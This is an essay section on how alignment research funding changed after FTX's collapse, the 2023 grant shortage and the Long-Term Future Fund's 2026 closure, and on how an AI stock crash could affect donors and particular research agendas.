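According to EconoTimes' *FTX Estate’s Anthropic Sale Returned $1.3 Billion; Stake Would Be $117.6 Billion* (2026), FTX's stake would have been worth $117.6 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion if Anthropic had issued no more shares in the meantime. Investors discussed that valuation before Anthropic's listing. Shortly before the listing, *Sam Bankman-Fried’s former employer Jane Street could share in $35 billion windfall* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reported that the buyers of the stake could share a windfall of about $35 billion. Alignment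 researchers did not lose this money, because it would have gone to FTX's creditors even if the shares had been sold later. But Anthropic could keep spending FTX's investment, including on its own alignment team, while many outside researchers lost their grants.

### The shortage of 2023

Many of those researchers turned to the Long-Term Future Fund, which specialised in small grants to individuals and new projects. It received 35 applications a month in late 2021, 69 in 2022 and 90 in early 2023 (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, *April 2023*, 2023). FTX's funding had probably drawn some of these people into the field, and the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4 attracted more.

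The Long-Term Future Fund raised its standards at the end of 2022 and would have refused 28% of the grants it had made earlier that year under the new ones. By July 2023 it had $993,000 in reserve, about a month's spending. It also put on hold about 40% of the grants that still met its standards, starting with the lowest-rated.

Zhang and Parikh (2023) describe how this affected applicants in *What Does a Marginal Grant at LTFF Look Like?* The fund's managers scored each application from −5 to +5. An average between 2.0 and 2.5 had once been enough, but by August 2023 an applicant needed 2.9. Zhang and Parikh combined real applications into fictional examples to show donors what more money would buy over six months.

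| If the fund raised | It could also pay for |
|---|---|
| $1 million | A year for someone with a machine-learning doctorate to develop a new approach to interpretability ($120,000) |
| $5 million | Nine months for a recent master's graduate to work on safety evaluations with a senior researcher ($75,000) |
| $7.5 million | A year for someone with a computer science doctorate to move into agent foundations, after an earlier grant had produced little ($85,000) |
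| $10 million | Six months for a junior software engineer to continue alignment research ($40,000) |

At that point the fund could afford everything in the first row and some projects like the one in the second. The agent foundations example ranks low, but the applicant's poor record would count against them in any subject. The examples suggest that the shortage mostly excluded people with few results so far, which could still harm an agenda that depended on newcomers.

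Open Philanthropy, the field's main donor, planned to raise its total giving across all causes from $650 million in 2022 to $700 million in 2023, according to *Observations on the funding landscape of EA and AI safety*. Yet in September 2023 the Long-Term Future Fund expected to be $450,000 a month short.

### Did funders lack money or time?

In July 2023 the alignment theorist John Wentworth wrote that grant-makers had told him for years that they had more money than good projects, but that within a month or two money had become the field's main constraint. Wentworth (2023), in *Alignment grantmaking is funding-limited right now*, advised applicants to ask for less and warned that grants for training newcomers had become harder to justify. His evidence was mostly conversations with grant-makers, and he was living on a Long-Term Future Fund grant himself.

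Applications to a new programme, Lightspeed Grants, supported his view. About 600 applicants asked for roughly $150 million, and the programme had $5 million to give. Even if only a tenth of the money requested was for good projects, it could have paid for only about a third of them.

Others commenting on Wentworth's post thought that funders had too few people to assess applications, and staff at Open Philanthropy had said the same. Only one person there worked mainly on grants for technical research. That person had started in November 2022 and spent the first few months on applicants affected by FTX's collapse. One reader counted 53 AI safety grants from Open Philanthropy in 2022, averaging $1.3 million, and 135 from the Long-Term Future Fund, averaging $38,000. A shortage of staff favours large grants, so it may be easier for an organisation to get $1 million than for an individual to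 get $10,000.

One reader objected that funding depended on whether grant-makers already knew the applicant, and that well-known people were more likely to found organisations. Another pointed out that Open Philanthropy had publicly raised its standards because less money was available, which a funder short only of staff would not need to do.

A potential donor also doubted that the Long-Term Future Fund was short of money, since its website showed a balance of $2 million. One of the fund's managers replied that it had already promised some of that money to researchers and was paying out more each month than it received.

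The two explanations are compatible. Open Philanthropy had money but few people to assess technical research, and the Long-Term Future Fund, which had people who could assess small projects, was short of money. Open Philanthropy partly addressed this by adding $2 for every $1 that small donors gave to the Long-Term Future Fund, up to $3.5 million.

Wentworth did not want governments to fill the funding gap. He argued that politicians cannot tell good alignment research from bad, so a lot of public money would attract useless projects and make the good ones harder to find. Another reader replied that France's many permanent academic posts had helped it excel in pure mathematics. The history of neural networks supports this reply, since Hinton and his colleagues had university jobs when their subject was unpopular. But mathematicians can check each other's proofs, whereas alignment researchers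 often disagree about whether a result matters.

### Where the researchers went

The available cases suggest that losing money more often moved people than ended an agenda.

| Researcher or group | Funding | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment Research Center | $1.25 million from FTX, which it planned to return | Open Philanthropy granted it the same amount |
| Ought | $5 million from FTX for Elicit | Elicit became a company in 2023 and raised $9 million |
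| FAR.AI, a research nonprofit | Short of money in 2023 | Secured more than $30 million in 2025 |
| Alexander Turner | $220,000 from the Long-Term Future Fund, approved but unpaid in mid-2023 | Joined Google DeepMind |
| Vanessa Kosoy | $100,000 from the Long-Term Future Fund for half of two years' salary | The learning-theoretic agenda had about three staff in 2025 |

Ought was also interested in commercial products, so it might have turned to investors even if FTX had survived. Turner was studying how to steer a model by changing its internal activity. Google DeepMind could pay him to continue working on alignment, but his decision to take the job may have had nothing to do with a delayed grant.

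Turner and Kosoy also benefited from grant-makers who did not share their views. Oliver Habryka, who assessed both applications, disagreed with much of Turner's approach but thought the work was good and had sometimes proved him wrong. He had not followed Kosoy's mathematics closely and relied on references from others. MIRI paid the other half of Kosoy's salary. By 2025 Kosoy's agenda also had support from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the British agency ARIA, so no single funder could easily end it.

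Having several funders is one of the main advantages of an organisation. If a group has four equal funders and one goes bankrupt, it loses a quarter of its income and can delay hiring, whereas a researcher living on a single six-month grant loses all their income if that funder fails. A member of FAR.AI wrote under Wentworth's post that the group could also save money by earning interest on its cash, negotiating with suppliers and cutting fringe benefits, while an individual has little to cut except their own pay. FAR.AI later raised over $30 million from several supporters, including Coefficient Giving and Schmidt Sciences, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026).

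Grant-makers considered paying researchers less so that the same money would support more of them in a bad year. Habryka had been setting stipends at about 30% below what the applicant could earn in industry. After FTX collapsed, he wondered whether to go lower, but he feared that talented researchers would leave.

Some people left alignment research or never managed to enter it. One person in a forum discussion had applied for alignment jobs and grants and ended up at a company that worked on AI capabilities. Another planned to treat alignment research as a volunteer project for the next six months. But others entered the field because of hard times elsewhere. A former Waymo employee took up interpretability after the company froze hiring, and someone who had worked at Amazon described a similar path. These are a few people who chose to comment, so we can't tell from their comments whether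 more researchers left than arrived.

Small grants remained hard to get after the worst of the shortage. In late 2024 the Long-Term Future Fund published *The Grant Decision Boundary*, which gave fictionalised examples of requests it had narrowly accepted or rejected. One was for a six-month stipend for independent research on detecting deception.

### Why the Long-Term Future Fund closed during a boom

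The Long-Term Future Fund survived the crisis of 2023. It gave away $5–6 million a year until 2024, but its public records show only $1.2 million for 2025, according to Manifund. Donors with AI wealth had more to give by then, so a general shortage of money probably doesn't explain the drop.

When the managers announced the closure in August 2026, the fund still had about $3.7 million, three times its recorded grants for the previous year. *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* gives several other reasons for closing. Other funders had begun making many small grants, and the managers had found work they considered more useful. Some of the grants they liked best, such as those to individuals and for-profit companies, created legal risks for the charity that housed the fund.

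The managers sent about $2.8 million to existing applicants and other projects, mostly through Lightcone Commons. They gave the remaining $0.9 million to a successor, the Transformative AI Fund, whose founders are betting that a lot of philanthropic money will soon arrive, according to *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*. The boom therefore helped end one source of small grants, by giving its managers better uses for their time, and then helped create another. The new fund did little for researchers who needed a small grant in 2025.

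### How far do these cases apply?

We cannot tell from the older cases how much the loss of money mattered, because the funders had scientific reasons to leave. Machine translation was poor in 1966, and expert systems were hard to maintain. The collapse of FTX is a better test because it had nothing to do with the quality of alignment research. If many researchers had stopped work afterwards, the loss of money would have been the obvious cause.

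No such fall is visible across the whole field. In Silva and Oduro's count, safety papers at the main conferences more than tripled between 2023 and 2024, and agent foundations output did not collapse. But conference papers can appear a year or more after the work begins, and counting them leaves out many of the independent researchers whom the shortage hurt most.

FTX's money was also spread across so many agendas that its loss did not fall mainly on any one of them. The episode is better evidence about which researchers are vulnerable than about which ideas are. Few established groups had come to rely on the fund for most of their income, because it existed for less than nine months.

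Researchers who lost one funder could look for another whose money came from somewhere else. OpenAI released ChatGPT 19 days after FTX filed for bankruptcy, and interest in AI rose just as cryptocurrency money disappeared. AI companies were soon hiring alignment researchers who might otherwise have needed grants. Donors whose fortunes did not depend on FTX could also step in. Similarly, in 2004, CIFAR and the universities could support neural network research whether or not investors cared about AI.

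## What would a fall in AI valuations do to alignment research now?

Researchers who lost FTX grants in 2022 could turn to AI companies and AI donors, whose money was growing. A fall in AI valuations would hurt both at once, and recent market falls have been fast. On 5 November 2026, an index of chip companies fell by as much as 11.2% (Reuters, *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day*, 2026). Two weeks later, the technology-heavy Nasdaq lost 10% and more than $4 trillion in value in a week (Croucher, *The AI crash is what the revolution needs*, 2026).

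Shares then had their best week in more than a year (Associated Press, *Stocks jump to close out erratic week*, 2026). But on 4 December, Nvidia's shares were down 8.1% with an hour of trading left, after a newspaper reported that OpenAI was behind its own revenue targets (Associated Press, *Drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks erase Wall Street's gain*, 2026). Grants take weeks or months to arrange, so it is too early to see any effect on research.

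### Todd's warning

In 2024, Benjamin Todd argued that a crash would hurt AI safety work in two main ways. Donors would have less to give, because much of their wealth depends on AI share prices and their other investments would probably fall too. People who had warned about powerful AI would also lose credibility, because the public might think they had fallen for a bubble. Cancelled projects and hostile press could then damage morale.

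Todd thought this could happen even if AI kept improving. Nvidia's share price had fallen by more than half in 2018 and again in 2022. Todd used the price of options, which investors buy to insure against such falls, to estimate a 15% chance that the share price would halve within a year. A reader using a different measure from the same market got about 5%. Those odds applied to 2024, but the mechanism still looks right. Todd suggested that a crash could start if AI revenue failed to double in a year. In November 2026 Nvidia reported that its revenue had more than doubled, and its shares still fell 23% in a week. Its chief executive had just resigned in a scandal, and high interest rates were making investors more cautious about the whole industry.

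Todd expected any shortage of grants to be milder than the one in 2023. That may be too optimistic, because the field now depends more on AI fortunes than it did then, although its largest organisations also have bigger reserves.

The damage to credibility would depend on the cause of the crash. One of Todd's readers pointed out that some campaigners want AI companies to fail, so a crash should hardly embarrass them. Todd replied that they might look good if accidents had brought the companies down, but silly if the technology had disappointed. *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble* raises another worry, that people who predicted powerful AI would claim they had been right all along, for example by crediting safety measures with slowing it down.

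A crash caused by interest rates or price competition would be weak evidence of what AI can do, and recent forecasts of its abilities have mostly been too low. But a minister deciding whether to renew a research programme may still take the crash as a sign that the technology has failed. Public funding depends less on share prices than private funding does, but it could still fall if AI lost credibility.

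### How much would a donor lose?

Suppose a donor has $10 billion, with 60% in AI shares and 40% in other investments. AI shares fall by half and everything else falls by 20%:

loss = (0.6 × 50%) + (0.4 × 20%) = 38%

The donor now has $6.2 billion. If they still give away 4% a year and a quarter of that goes to alignment, their alignment spending falls from $100 million to $62 million. They could keep it at $100 million by giving away about 6.5% a year. But if the crash convinces them that powerful AI is further off and they cut their giving to 2%, alignment gets $31 million.

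Other donors with $10 billion would fare differently in the same crash:

| Position before the crash | Total afterwards | Of which in a foundation | Fall in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% AI shares, 40% other investments | $6.2 billion | none | 38% |
| Everything in one AI company, which falls by half | $5 billion | none | 50% |
| Everything in one AI company, which falls by 80% | $2 billion | none | 80% |
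| 60/40, with $3 billion of the AI shares in a foundation that keeps them | $6.2 billion | $1.5 billion | 38% |
| 60/40, with $3 billion of the AI shares in a foundation that sold them for cash | $7.7 billion | $3 billion | 23% |

A donor who moves shares into a foundation can't take them back, but the foundation can still lose money if their price falls before it sells them. In the last row, the foundation can pay for everything it had planned.

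A single company can also do much better than its industry. Anthropic's shares closed at $106.45 on the last day of November, 28% above the price of its initial public offering earlier that month. The main index of chip companies lost 11.7% over the whole month, according to the Chinese business site TMTPost's *美股收评：三大指数集体收涨，Anthropic涨近16%*. Over longer periods, a single company is less likely to do well. In *Most donors get risk wrong* (2026), Jack Lewars, who advises large donors, cites a study of about 26,000 American shares since 1926, which found that most earned less over their lifetimes than short-term government debt and that the most common result was a total loss.

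The new AI fortunes are so large that even a severe crash would leave a great deal to give away. The pledge by Anthropic's founders was worth $112 billion at the listing price. If the shares fell by 80%, it would still be worth about $22 billion, more than 20 times what Coefficient Giving expected to commit to AI safety in 2026. Researchers might therefore be hurt more by delayed donations than by the loss of donors' wealth, if donors who had planned to sell in 2027 waited for the price to recover.

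### Holding AI shares on purpose

Some donors have a charitable reason to accept this risk. *Divest, Disregard, or Double Down?* (Roth Tran, 2019) introduced mission hedging, in which a foundation invests in companies whose activities it opposes. For example, a foundation that fights climate change might own oil shares. If the world burns more oil than expected, the foundation has more money when there is more damage to prevent. An alignment donor who holds AI shares would likewise have more to give if AI advanced quickly.

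Whether this works depends on how much good a dollar does in each case. Suppose fast and slow AI progress are equally likely. Ordinary investments will be worth $100 million either way, while AI shares will be worth $160 million if progress is fast and $40 million if it is slow. Both average $100 million. Counting a dollar's benefit under slow progress as 1, the average benefit, in millions, is:

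| Benefit of a dollar under fast progress | Ordinary investments | AI shares |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | (100 × 2 + 100 × 1) / 2 = 150 | (160 × 2 + 40 × 1) / 2 = 180 |
| 0.5 | (100 × 0.5 + 100 × 1) / 2 = 75 | (160 × 0.5 + 40 × 1) / 2 = 60 |

Mission hedging is the better strategy in the first row because alignment research is more urgent when AI advances quickly. It is the worse one in the second row, where a dollar does less good under fast progress. That could happen if there were too little time left to hire people and finish the research, or because other donors own the same shares and would become richer at the same time. Lewars makes the corresponding point about a crash, when most of effective altruism's funding would fall together and a donor who still had money could do the most good with it.

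The strategy also requires share prices to follow AI progress, and Nvidia's bad week shows that they can follow it only loosely. Roth Tran told the American Economic Association (2019) that it was "a specific strategy for specific foundations" and not an argument against selling such shares in general.

Mission hedging creates a conflict of interest, because a donor who owns AI shares loses money if governments slow the industry down or researchers show that its methods are unsafe. One of Todd's readers compared such donors to climate philanthropists who own oil companies. Keeping the shares in a charitable account removes the personal profit, but the donor may still want a billion dollars to give away rather than a hundred million.

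Todd shared some of this unease but thought the cost of selling could be enormous. If AI companies grew from 5% of the stock market to more than half of it, their shares would do roughly ten times better than the market. A donor who had switched to an index fund would miss about 90% of the possible gain.

### Should donors sell now?

Anthropic's staff could sell some of their shares in April 2026, but so many kept theirs that buyers could not get all the shares they wanted. Lewars, who reports this, concedes that keeping the shares paid off handsomely. He still advises donors to diversify their investments and work out how much they can securely promise for two years, because a charity that gets one large grant and no second one may be worse off than if it had received no grant at all. Lewars manages a charitable fund, so he has an interest in donors having cash to give.

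*Reasons to sell frontier lab equity to donate now* goes further and urges people with shares in AI companies to sell them and give the money away. One argument in the discussion is that money will be much more plentiful later, while attention for projects that are important but hard to assess will be scarce. If so, a dollar does more good now. Another is that donors used to have good reason to wait for more information, but powerful AI is now so close that new projects are running out of time to start.

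The philosopher William MacAskill has suggested that donors could invest some money to give later, but that money is often best spent now on preparing to give more effectively at the crucial time. *Contra MacAskill on saving money* replies that ordinary donations also help donors prepare, since a new organisation needs years to work out what to do and hire people. An alignment group that starts in 2026 could put a large donation to use in 2029. If donors invest their money until then instead, there may be few groups ready to spend it.

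Many shareholders could not sell their shares. Manifund's *Proposal Anthropic equity swap*, written when Anthropic was still private, offered a way around this. In its example, an employee wants to give $100,000 to the training fellowship MATS but has only shares. The employee puts in $25,000 worth, which Anthropic's matching scheme raises to $100,000. An outside donor with cash then pays MATS and takes over the charitable interest in the shares, along with the risk that they will lose value.

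The example used a $60 billion valuation for Anthropic. If the company had issued no new shares since then, the outside donor would have had about $2.5 million to give away at the listing valuation of $1.5 trillion. The true figure is lower because the company did issue more shares. MATS would have had the $100,000 much earlier, and would have kept it if Anthropic had failed.

### Which agendas are most exposed?

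A crash would affect researchers at AI companies through budgets rather than donations. Most alignment experiments are funded from spending on research and training, which companies can cut within months, while they can't easily get out of long contracts for data centres. Gan's model suggests that a crash would also partly offset this loss, because with fewer customers waiting for chips, each safety experiment would cost the company less in lost sales.

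An agenda is more vulnerable if it has high computing costs, relies on one funder, needs companies' own models, or has little prospect of earning revenue. The table scores each factor from 0 (low exposure) to 2 (high exposure). The resulting ranking is an inference from how these agendas work and who pays for them, and nobody has tested it in a crash.

| Agenda | Computing | One funder | Company models | Lack of revenue | Total |
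|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated alignment theory (Resolution) | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| Model organisms | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Learning from human feedback | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Safety evaluations | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| AI control | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Interpretability | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Scalable oversight | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Agent foundations | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 |

Only the top place in the ranking is clear, since changing a single score would reorder most of the rest. Weighting the scores equally also makes learning from human feedback look more fragile than it is. It needs a lot of computing, but companies use it to make products that customers pay for, so they would probably cut it last. Agent foundations has a low score because it is cheap to keep going. A theorist could still lose their only grant, but a small donor could rescue the agenda with a sum that would hardly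 help Resolution.

Resolution's funding may still be safe for a while. If it had 60 staff at $500,000 a year each and spent $20 million a year on computing, the $108 million already committed would last just over two years. The conditional $52 million does not depend on share prices, and a slump in the industry would make the hiring condition easier to meet.

A crash would endanger Resolution when it needed to raise more money. It plans to seek larger sums from several sources once it has shown that its approach works, and it cites the OpenAI Foundation and the money from Anthropic's listing as reasons to expect more philanthropy. Those sources would shrink together. Having several funders protects a group if one donor changes their mind, but it gives much less protection against a market fall if they all own AI shares. Other groups would also be affected, because Resolution's grant includes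 a small budget for outside research and shared services.

A multi-year grant protects researchers only if the funder has already paid or set the money aside. MIRI's largest cryptocurrency gift was safe from later price falls because the institute sold the tokens immediately. FTX's grantees had only been promised money, and those promises were not kept after the company collapsed. Redwood Research's two-year grant is long enough to outlast a scare like November's, but perhaps not a long depression in AI investment.

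### The case that a crash would help

A crash could make experiments cheaper. Companies would still own their chips, and if demand fell they would have to rent them out at lower prices. Croucher cites as a precedent the telecoms boom of the late 1990s, after which many network builders went bankrupt but their networks stayed in use. Chips wear out or become outdated much sooner than cables, so the low prices might last only a few years. Companies would also build less. UBS analysts, cited by Reuters, estimated that pauses in construction could put at risk about 30% of the new data-centre capacity expected in the United States in 2028.

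A fall in valuations could also make it easier for nonprofits to hire talented people. Coefficient Giving has struggled to hire candidates who could earn millions of dollars a year at an AI company, and much of that pay is in shares. After a crash, a nonprofit salary would look more attractive, but nonprofits would need donors who could still fund it. The gain would be largest if some donors had sold their shares beforehand.

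Neglected topics might benefit most from a change in expectations about how long AI development will take. MIRI gave up on agent foundations because it thought there was too little time left. If a crash slowed AI development by several years, research that needs a decade would look more worthwhile. Todd argued that a crash would probably come with a delay in dangerous AI, which would partly make up for the lost funding. But slower progress could persuade donors that the problem can wait.

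The campaigner Remmelt Ellen sees a crash mainly as a political opportunity. *We're not prepared for an AI market crash*, written when OpenAI and Anthropic were each losing more than $5 billion a year, argues that a crash would be the best time to restrict AI companies, because they would be short of money and distracted, and journalists and the public would turn against them. Ellen thinks the AI safety community would waste the chance because it has put its people inside companies and government institutes, its warnings about powerful AI would sound absurd after a crash, and it has little experience of civil disobedience or of building coalitions with groups such as artists, privacy campaigners and religious communities. Ellen therefore wants donors to fund a separate movement before the crash comes.

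Readers objected that Ellen had not yet said what the movement would do. They also argued that a failing AI company would probably sell itself to a richer one, such as Microsoft, and its researchers would carry on there. People would keep using AI, they said, and cheaper computing would help the surviving developers wait for investors to return. Ellen replied that the failure of one leading company could destroy confidence in the others, and one sceptical reader still put the chance of such a chain of failures at 25%.

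Anthropic's finances have since improved, and it had positive cash flow in the first half of 2026, so it is harder to argue that every leading developer would run out of money. Ellen also accepts that computing would become cheap, but is alarmed because researchers who no longer had to build chatbots for impatient investors could use idle chips to invent more efficient kinds of AI. Alignment researchers could rent the same chips, but so could the far larger number of people working to make AI more capable.
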